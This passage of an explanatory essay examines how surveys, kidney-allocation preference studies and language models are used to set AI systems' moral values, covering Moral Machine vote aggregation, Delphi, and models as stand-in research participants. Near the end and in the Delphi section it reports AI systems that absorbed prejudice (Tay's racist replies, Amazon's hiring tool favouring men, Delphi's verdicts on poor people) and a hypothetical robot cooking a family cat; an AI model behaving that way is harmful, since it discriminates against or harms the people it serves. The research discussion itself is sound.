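Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The system combines the voters by averaging their weights. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, most common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest average score. The car can therefore skip the election and pick that outcome, which matters when it has a fraction of a second to decide.

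Averaging voters' weights can produce a choice that most of them would usually reject. For example, three voters might have to choose between sparing an executive and sparing a homeless person who is otherwise alike. Two voters give high status a weight of −1, so each would spare the homeless person 84% of the time. The third gives it a weight of +3 and would almost always spare the executive. The average weight is +0.33, so the car spares the executive. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is an approximation, which they use because they found no simple way to calculate the best summary of the voters' predicted rankings.

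A more serious problem is that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Suppose 98 of 100 voters give gender no weight and the other two give being a woman a weight of 0.5. The average weight is 0.01, so if a man and a woman are otherwise alike, the car will spare the woman every time. The 98 might have wanted to vote against using gender, but the system treats them as abstaining. It also turns a slight average preference into a rule without exceptions, so a car could behave the same way whether the group was split 51 to 49 or unanimous.

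*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the original experiment as purely descriptive, although he and two of his co-authors also co-wrote the voting proposal. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged the change of purpose, writing that they had realised the data could be used to automate decisions as well as to describe people. Other researchers have used moral dilemmas as benchmarks, which test whether an AI system gives the right answer, and some have tested language models on the Moral Machine's accident scenarios. If a benchmark treats the majority's answers as correct, a system can score well by copying a preference that the majority would not want it to act on.

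### The German rule against choosing by personal features

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry proposed rules for automated driving. According to Awad and colleagues, its seventh rule gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma, which agrees with the Moral Machine results. The ninth forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age or gender. It leaves open whether engineers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many, but bars those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

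The ninth rule conflicts with the Moral Machine's strong preference for the young. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child in such a dilemma, though they don't say that governments must follow the public. But a rule that favors the young could also cause a backlash. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group caused more outrage than cars that chose their victims at random. The public's answers about age depend so much on the question that the Moral Machine alone is an unreliable basis for predicting public anger.

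Whether the commission's rule is right does not depend on any of these surveys, because whether a person's age should affect her chance of being killed is a moral question, like whether personal force matters in the footbridge case. Noothigattu and colleagues' system could comply with the rule if its designers removed age, gender, fitness and status before anyone voted, but then the commission, rather than the voters, would have decided which preferences count.

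Some researchers give surveys a more limited role. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual reality with text surveys of traffic dilemmas and says that such studies can show where intuitions conflict with regulations but are not meant as a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations and describes a "hybrid" approach that combines the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Unlike a system that only adds up answers, both approaches leave room to reject a popular one.

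All these uses assume that people have settled preferences to report. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues allowed that the two methods might instead be measuring different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". The Moral Machine data are of little use for testing this, because the software chose from about 26 million possible accidents and almost never showed anyone the same one twice.

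## Kidney allocation: when the same person answers differently

Studies of kidney allocation can test whether people have settled moral preferences, because researchers have repeatedly given the same people the same choices. The researchers describe two patients and ask which should get the only available kidney. As with the Moral Machine, they aim to learn from the answers how an algorithm should rank people.

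### Why an algorithm needs a tie-breaker

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would donate one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. In the simplest trade, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. A trade can also loop through more pairs, but surgeons must do all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. With many pairs there are too many combinations for people to search, so several countries use algorithms to find the set of trades with the most transplants.

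Sometimes two sets are equally large. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes one pair in which the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B, and two pairs with the reverse. The first pair can trade with either of the others, so one of the two type B patients will not be matched. A standard algorithm chooses between them according to arbitrary details of the software.

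To find a better rule, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which features should and shouldn't affect a patient's priority. They kept the three most popular: age, health problems people can control, and health problems they can't. Age was by far the most popular, though it had appeared in the survey as an example. They then built eight patient profiles from these features and asked 289 other people to choose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs.

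To turn the choices into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that:

probability of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
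| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By this formula, about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second (1/1.236). The adapted algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score.

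Freedman and colleagues ran 20 five-year simulations. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. The adapted one matched the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood type O.

They also tried evenly spaced scores, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. In principle, this can reverse a decision. With the original scores, saving the first and last patients in the table (1.003 in total) beats saving the second and third (0.339), but with the new scores the second and third win by 1.997 to 1.993. The change made very little difference in the simulations, so the results depended mainly on the ranking.

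Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. But paired comparisons have already influenced American organ policy. According to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), policymakers have used them to quantify the values of surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators.

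### How often people change their answers

Freedman and colleagues showed each person each pair only once, so they could not measure test-retest stability, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured it in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to disguise the repetition. The first study analysed 19 people. The second analysed 52, who saw each repeated pair twice per session, so anyone who completed all ten sessions judged each of those pairs 20 times.

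Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more common answer. Stability was about 99% for the easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed. The table shows the three hard pairs from the second study.

| Hard pair | Answers for patient A | Average stability | Average time for usual answers | Average time for unusual answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
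| First | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

In the second pair, for example, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited three.

On pairs that divided people, about 10% to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice (10% to 18% according to the paper's abstract). Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had found a similar result for trolley-style dilemmas, where 8% to 20% of participants switched sides when asked again.

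The measure overstates how consistent people are. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. The averages and spread in the second study imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ about one time in five.

The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was difficulty, meaning how close the two patients' scores were under a model fitted to each person's choices. On the hard pairs, people were more consistent when the gap between the scores was larger (r = 0.43). Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Leaving out quick answers did not raise stability in the second study, and people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since one easy pair differed on all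 five features and still had 99% stability.

This is awkward for anyone fitting such a model, because close calls show most clearly where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. In active learning, software selects the questions likely to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the method's value depends on how much people's answers vary.

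### What instability does to the weights

Boerstler and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each feature a weight and adds up each patient's points. For a single pair, the model estimates the gap in points from how often someone chooses each patient:

gap = ln(share of answers for A / share of answers for B)

Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life and patient B has waited five years longer. Four invented people judge many pairs like this one over two weeks. The table shows how often they choose A.

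| Person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Both weeks | Fitted gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a steady view | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Has the same view, but one answer in five is a slip | 74% | 74% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Changes her mind | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Forms a view while answering | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.85 |

The second person agrees with the first but seems to care only half as much. Asking her more often helps show which patient she favours. A single answer points to the other patient 26% of the time, while the majority of nine answers does so only about 6% of the time. But repeated asking doesn't recover how strongly she favours that patient, because even with a thousand answers, about 74% would point to the patient she favours. Underestimating her preference may do little harm in a tie-breaker like Freedman and colleagues', where the ranking is what matters.

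Averaging distorts the third person's answers more. She had a clear view each week, yet the fitted model represents her as indifferent. A survey that stopped after the first week would have recorded a view she was about to abandon. The fourth person's gap is close to the second's, but while averaging makes sense for the second person, the fourth person's later answers are a better guide to what she thinks.

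### Noise or a change of mind?

These people are hard to tell apart in real data. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair went against the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the trend was weak (rank correlation of −0.12).

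The 196 people with steadier answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts. Another 55 people often changed their answers while their fitted weights stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a settled view. The remaining 153 were unstable in both their answers and their weights.

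The shifts in that last group's fitted weights could reflect changing preferences or careless answers, since each session supplied only 60 choices to estimate eight weights. The prediction errors are better evidence of real change. In three of four tests, when Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session, its errors for this group grew as it predicted later answers. Constant noise would not make errors grow over time, although increasing fatigue could. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone cannot reveal why someone's preferences changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

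### Do people add up weights?

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about those reasons. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A simple weighted sum would give the second child as many points as the first. For others, how much one feature mattered depended on another, so that dependants counted only if the patient was young.

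Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure about some of their judgements. Yet when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing features was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

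Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a two-stage model to capture such rules. It first transforms each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some", and then compares the patients. They report that it predicts kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier models. It also produces a rule that a participant could read and dispute.

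A model like this can account for answers that look erratic under a simple weighted model. But any fixed rule that always picks a winner gives the same answer to the same pair, so a more complicated rule can't explain why people change their answers when a pair is repeated. One possible reason is that they are torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that someone with two strong priorities in conflict may answer arbitrarily when forced to choose, and that standard models treat this as noise. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. They also point out that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, such as wanting kidneys shared fairly between groups, and a person can't express these by choosing between two patients.

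### Can a group be steadier than its members?

Defenders of surveys can reply that a kidney exchange needs one policy for everybody, and that changes in individual answers cancel out in a large group. Boerstler and colleagues did not measure whether group averages were stable, but their figures for the hard pairs allow a rough test.

If the 52 people in the second study change their answers independently of one another, the share choosing patient A in a single round would typically fall within about 4 percentage points of its long-run average. A has a clear lead in the first and third pairs, so the majority there would almost never reverse. In the second pair, A has only 52.9%, so B would win about one round in four. That would fall to about 6% of rounds with 289 people, the number in Freedman and colleagues' survey. The reply is therefore largely right about random changes, except when opinion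 is almost evenly divided.

The interviews reused the first two hard pairs with different people, which provides a small check on the earlier results. Most interviewees chose Patient A in both pairs, by 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. The majority had made the same choices before, but 20 people are too few to show much.

The average answer can be steady even when people persistently disagree. If everyone had been indifferent about the second pair and answered at random, average stability would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most people had a usual answer, and the votes were split almost equally between the two patients. A rule based on the average would always favor the same group, like the voting system for cars. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) instead allows for differences between people. An average is also little use for a tool meant to advise one doctor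 according to her own values.

The calculation depends on people changing their answers independently. If many of them form their views while answering, or hear the same news story, their changes may move the average in one direction. A larger survey that asked everyone only once would not solve this problem, because it would only measure their first answers more precisely.

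## Language models as moral judges and substitute participants

Asking hundreds of people the same questions on several occasions, as the kidney researchers did, is slow and expensive. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, seem to offer two shortcuts. A developer can train a model on many people's moral judgements and then ask it about new cases, or a psychologist can give an existing model the vignettes she would have given to participants.

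### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a model on moral judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe it as a model that predicts how people would judge an everyday act. It learned from 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated, white Americans working online. The judgements concern what someone does, and effects of that kind replicated best in Cova and colleagues' sample. Delphi could take some account of context. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

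Delphi matched 92.8% of the human judgements held back from its training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, reports a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 (2023). These scores are now dated, and the comparison favoured Delphi because it was trained on data from the same source as the test. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% once the researchers showed it some examples, so much of its deficit came from not having seen what kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data, which suggests that most of the test cases were easy.

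Visitors to Delphi's website soon found that some of its verdicts changed with the wording. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

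Jiang and colleagues tested one change of wording by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements, but only 0.2% when they said that people "should have" each right. This difference is partly reasonable, since someone can deny that North Koreans have a right in practice while believing that they should have it. But the errors varied by group. Delphi rejected about 6% of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class, most often those about poor and homeless people.

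By 2025, Jiang and colleagues had concluded that learning from the crowd was not enough, because a model that does so also picks up the crowd's prejudices. They wrote that Delphi mainly reflects the views of one part of the US population. For example, it classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. They retrained Delphi on topics where it had made mistakes, which reduced the share of rights it rejected to 0.7% with the original wording. They also built a version that checks the model's predictions against ten moral rules. Both repairs require somebody to decide which of the crowd's judgements to overrule, as the German commission did when it excluded age and gender.

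Delphi's developers still describe it as a model of what people think, and say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in its data. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a system that gives moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms whatever its developers intended. The objection is strongest for the public website, which answered more than four million queries. A visitor who asks whether an act is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received a verdict, even if the developers meant it as a prediction about American survey workers.

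### A correlation that says less than it seems to

Researchers then became interested in general-purpose models as substitutes for participants. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could replace participants in at least some studies.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the models were responding to familiar strings of words. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical),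 and gave both versions to four models ten times each. One of the models was Centaur, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 70b on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its developers claimed that it could simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
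|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

People approved of campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (average rating 2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini's average rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The model's average stayed on the same side of zero for all 30 scenarios, while people's average crossed zero for eight.

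People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54, so a model that ignored the new wording and repeated people's ratings of the old wording would also score 0.54 in the third column. GPT-4o-mini did no better. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, but with only 30 scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even the near-perfect correlations for the original wording show only that the models could tell helping from harming, not that they weighed one harm against another as people do. People's average rating was above 2.3 for 16 of the original scenarios and below −1.9 for the other 14. If a rater scored the first group +1 for "good" and the second −1 for "bad", those scores would correlate with people's ratings at 0.99, according to a calculation from the published averages.

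Some of the reworded scenarios are odd, which weakens the test. In one, a person closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People's ratings of the new versions varied a lot, and an average near zero may reflect confusion as much as a moral view. The models also had modest abilities even by 2025 standards, and stronger ones may notice a changed word more reliably. But the example of the prisoners is clear, and a psychologist who wants to study a new case cannot know in advance whether a model will respond to the new part.

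### Asking the question the other way round

Slightly rewording a question without changing its meaning can also reverse a model's advice. In a 2023 study, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT gave advice both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The study also concluded that the advice influenced people's own judgements. That conclusion is based on the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but it could have created a difference between the groups, as in the experiments on quick decisions.

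In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people with several chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Unlike people, most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The researchers traced both tendencies to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

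A researcher who asks the question in only one form cannot separate these two biases. The invented figures below show a model's answers to a switch case.

| Question | Yes | No | In favour of pulling the lever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Should she pull the lever? | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Should she leave the lever alone? | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The first question alone would suggest a strong omission bias, and the second alone would suggest the opposite. The last column averages 45% in favour of pulling, so the model leans only slightly towards doing nothing. Its main tendency is to say "no", which it does 75% of the time.

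### Repeating whole experiments on models

Experimenters usually care less about single ratings than about whether changing the vignette changes the answers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) describes an early test in which models simulated the participants in four classic experiments. The newer models at the time reproduced the results of three, including Stanley Milgram's study of people who obeyed orders to give electric shocks. In the fourth, on how well a crowd's guesses average out, the guesses from ChatGPT and GPT-4 were too accurate to resemble those of a human crowd.

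The largest test, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), covers 156 experiments from 50 articles in psychology and management journals. Cui, Li and Zhou gave the original materials to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and collected as many answers as the original studies had participants. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the significant main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions reappeared in the same direction.

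These rates are higher than the 49.3% of papers that replicated with people in Tyner and colleagues' project, but the two samples are very different. Cui and colleagues used only written scenarios and left out experiments that relied on priming, so their sample excludes many of the context-based effects that replicate worst. They also adapted the prompts in about a third of the studies, after trial runs to check that the models detected the change in the vignette.

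A high replication rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a faithful substitute for human participants should fail to reproduce a false finding. Cui and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with people, so it's unclear how many of the effects they recovered would replicate in humans.

The models were least reliable on sensitive subjects. GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects in studies that did not involve race and 41.5% in those that did. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to give socially acceptable answers. Replication rates were also lower for studies involving gender and ethics, so moral psychology is one of the fields where models are least trustworthy as substitutes for human participants.

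### Why the effects come out too large

Effects were about two to three times as large in the models as in people, measured on a transformed correlation scale. The models also gave significant results for 68% to 83% of the main effects that were not significant in the original studies.

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Models do not get tired or distracted, so they might reveal subtle effects that noise hides in people. Alternatively, the significant results might be false positives. The way effect sizes are calculated shows how a trivial difference could produce such results. Suppose a change of wording raises the average rating by 0.1 points in both people and a model, and each version gets 50 answers.

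| | Standard deviation | d | Significant? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| People | 1.5 | 0.07 | No |
| Model | 0.2 | 0.50 | Yes |

Cohen's d divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of the answers, so the same difference gives a larger d for a model, whose answers usually vary much less than people's. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) gave 60 scenarios from Greene's research to 30 people and ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on them 30 times each. The difference between impersonal cases, such as diverting a trolley, and personal ones, such as pushing a man, was d = 0.69 in people, 2.23 in text-davinci-002 and 12.11 in text-davinci-003. An effect of 12 is almost never seen in human samples, and it probably means that text-davinci-003 gave almost the same set of answers on every run.

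A language model's answers sometimes do not vary at all. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) ran GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen on experiments that many laboratories had repeated. In some cases it could not calculate an effect because a model kept giving the "correct" answer.

Thirty runs of one model are closer to one participant answering 30 times than to 30 participants, so a significant result means that this model reliably responds to the wording. It doesn't show how widely people share a response. On the kidney question that split people almost evenly, a model that always chose patient A would look stable but show none of the disagreement. Researchers can ask a model to play different characters, but Schröder and colleagues cite several studies in which this failed to reproduce the variety of human answers.

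### Why a model cannot confirm a paper it was trained on

A replication is informative because its result depends on whether the effect exists. The new participants usually have not read the paper, so they have no reason to produce the published pattern unless the experiment causes it. A language model may have been trained on the paper, on summaries of it or on news about it. If it then produces the published pattern, it may only be repeating what the paper reported, a problem researchers call contamination.

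In terms of odds, the earlier formula for the share of significant results that are true comes down to the ratio in brackets:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a positive result if the claim is true / chance of a positive result if it is false)

If a replication with new human participants has a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. That result would raise the probability of a claim that began with even odds to 94%. If a language model has learned a paper's result from its training data and reproduces it 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, a positive result is equally likely in both cases. The probability of the claim then stays at 50%, even if the model is run another thousand times.

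From 2012 until the failed replications of 2020, most writing about the signature experiments accepted that signing at the top of a form makes people more honest. A model trained on that text could have appeared to confirm the finding, even though the largest study behind it used fabricated data.

Cui and colleagues argue that contamination had little to do with their results. The articles were mostly behind paywalls, GPT-4 could not describe them accurately when asked, and each prompt contained only one condition of an experiment, so no prompt showed what was being compared. These points make simple recall less likely. But abstracts and press reports are often free to read, and text can influence a model's answers even if the model can't identify the source. The same defence can't be made for Knobe's chairman, the footbridge case or the Moral Machine, because many web pages explain both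 the cases and the usual answers.

The ratio also seems low even without contamination, judging by their own figures. The models gave significant results about as often when the original study had found nothing (68% to 83%) as when it had found an effect (73% to 81%). If the significant results for the null findings were split evenly between the two directions, each direction would appear about 38% of the time. The ratio would then be about 2, which would raise a 50% probability to only 67%. This rough estimate may be too low, because small samples probably missed some real effects in the original studies, as in the Pipeline Project.

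A model can also reproduce a false finding that was not in its training data. Psychologists often test plausible ideas, such as that disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher. A model trained on human writing learns how people expect others to behave, so it may produce the predicted result for much the same reason that the researchers predicted it.

Cui and colleagues and Schröder and colleagues both think models can still play a smaller role by helping with pilot studies, where confusing questions are easy to fix. Schröder and colleagues add that researchers need to check a model against human answers in each new application. That removes much of the saving, since the people who provide those answers could have taken part in the study instead.

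### Turning a human experiment into one for AI agents

Some researchers repeat human experiments on models to learn about the models themselves. This avoids the problem of confirmation, because the claim is no longer about people. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto presented the Moral Machine's dilemmas to chatbots in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) cite his study in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* as evidence that moral verdicts vary substantially from model to model.

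Deck and colleagues argue that such a study is closer to a translation than a repetition, and their method, NormCoRe, documents the choices involved. Its four layers cover which language model stands in for a person; what role, memory and language each agent has; how the agents take turns to speak; and what replaces procedures such as paying participants. For each choice, researchers explain whether they kept the original feature or substituted something else, and test whether the choice changes the result.

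They tried the method on an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fair rules when they do not know what position they will occupy. Groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before learning which income class they would fall into. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The AI version replaced the students with language models that spoke in turn and received imaginary money. Researchers who study humans would call this a conceptual replication.

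| Groups | Average income with a guaranteed minimum | Highest income for the worst-off | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 34 human groups | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 33 groups, Gemini 2.5 models | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 33 groups, three Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 33 groups, three other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 34 groups in English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 groups in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
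| 34 groups in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that AI groups favour the same principle as people and agree on it more readily. With so few groups, a gap of 29 to 23 is on the edge of statistical significance. The remaining rows make any general claim about "AI groups" doubtful, because agreement varied with the language used. In English, 88% of the AI groups settled on the most popular principle, compared with 68% of the human groups, but in Spanish only 50% did.

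The 14 groups that favoured the worst-off do not show that Chinese models make distinct judgements about justice. The Chinese and American sets each contained only three models, which differed in size and purpose as well as country. The American set, for example, included Grok Code Fast 1, a model designed for programming.

Deck and colleagues warn against "translation hacking", which means adjusting the set-up until the agents give the desired answer. This is the same fault as flexible analysis in human studies, but there are more choices to exploit and another attempt costs almost nothing. A registered report would limit it, as it does in human studies, by fixing the model, language and prompts before anyone sees the results.

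However, no plan can keep the participants the same. Deck and colleagues call results from AI agents "time-bound snapshots", and the models in their own 2026 paper all date from 2025. OpenAI has withdrawn both models that Garcia and colleagues tested, so nobody outside the company can now try to directly replicate the effect of 12.11.

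## How an unreliable finding would distort an AI system's values

A language model can't confirm a published finding about people, so a designer who wants to rely on such a finding needs researchers to repeat the experiment with people. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed doing this systematically, starting with the findings that matter most for AI. How much harm a false finding could do depends on whether the designer uses it as a set of judgements to imitate, a starting point for learning, or a guide to correcting people's biases.

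### A plan to replicate the most important findings first

Sarma and colleagues considered AI systems that learn values by watching what people do. Such a system must begin with a rough assumption about what people want, which it then revises. They thought neuropsychology, the study of how the mind depends on the brain, could supply a better starting assumption.

Their reason was safety. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't recognise what the animal means to the family. If the robot learned only by trial and error, it might cook the cat before discovering its mistake. If it expected from the start that people are attached to their companions, it would need fewer examples and so have fewer chances to do harm while it learned.

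Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest that an AI system start with the emotions humans share with other mammals. They take a list of seven from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, grief and play. The system would then learn what human thought and culture have added.

Researchers disagree about whether humans have seven innate emotions. Sarma and colleagues cite Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who argues that people construct most emotions through social inference, and that some of the older research is unreliable. If she is right, an AI system that started from those seven emotions would interpret human behaviour using the wrong categories.

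Sarma and colleagues therefore wanted to find the "linchpin" results, which would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of research if they held up. They suggested that researchers nominate studies on an open website and debate them until they agreed on priorities. They also proposed workshops and special journal issues for disputes too broad for any single replication to settle.

*How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) points out that researchers have little time and money for replications, so the order matters. One way to choose is to multiply the probability that a finding is false by the loss from relying on it if it is. Suppose one finding has a 5% chance of being false and would ruin a whole design that cost 100 units, while another has a 50% chance of being false and would ruin a feature that cost 4. The expected losses are 5 and 2, so the first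 finding should be tested first, even though it is less likely to be false.

In 2018, Sarma and colleagues announced an online project to collect suggestions for studies. As of 2026, no replications from it appear to have been published. Researchers still cite the proposal, for instance in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). Researchers in other projects have tested many findings that bear on human values, but they chose findings that were famous, highly cited, randomly drawn or cheap to repeat, not findings that an AI system might depend on.

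### Errors in the judgements a system imitates

When developers train a system on people's moral judgements, it learns the errors in those judgements along with everything else. Collecting more answers removes only some of these errors:

expected squared error = bias² + (variance of answers / number of answers)

Suppose people who had thought carefully about Dana and the wallet would rate her conduct 5.0 on average, but the wording of the question raises every answer by 0.3. If the standard deviation is 1.5, sampling variance adds 0.0225 to the mean squared error with 100 answers and only 0.0002 with 10,000. The bias adds 0.09 however many people answer. A larger sample therefore makes the system more confident in the wrong rating, 5.3.

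The errors can do more damage once the system acts on what it has learned. If it chooses among 100 equally good actions, and its estimates of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the action with the highest estimate will typically look about 1.25 points better than it is, because it is the one with the largest positive error. Publication bias exaggerates effects in the same way.

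*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) describes two systems that learned prejudice from human data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, its replies began to resemble them, and Microsoft shut it down. Amazon spent four years developing software to assess job applicants, but the training data came mostly from men, and the software learned to favour characteristics associated with men. A system trained on participants' answers in psychology experiments could absorb prejudice in the same way, although neither company was using such experiments.

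A false finding about an outside influence on moral judgement does less harm to an AI system's values than one might expect. If a bad smell doesn't affect moral judgement, it doesn't distort answers collected in a smelly room, whatever the published paper claimed. The greater danger is that a developer mistakes one sample's answers to one form of a question for what people value.

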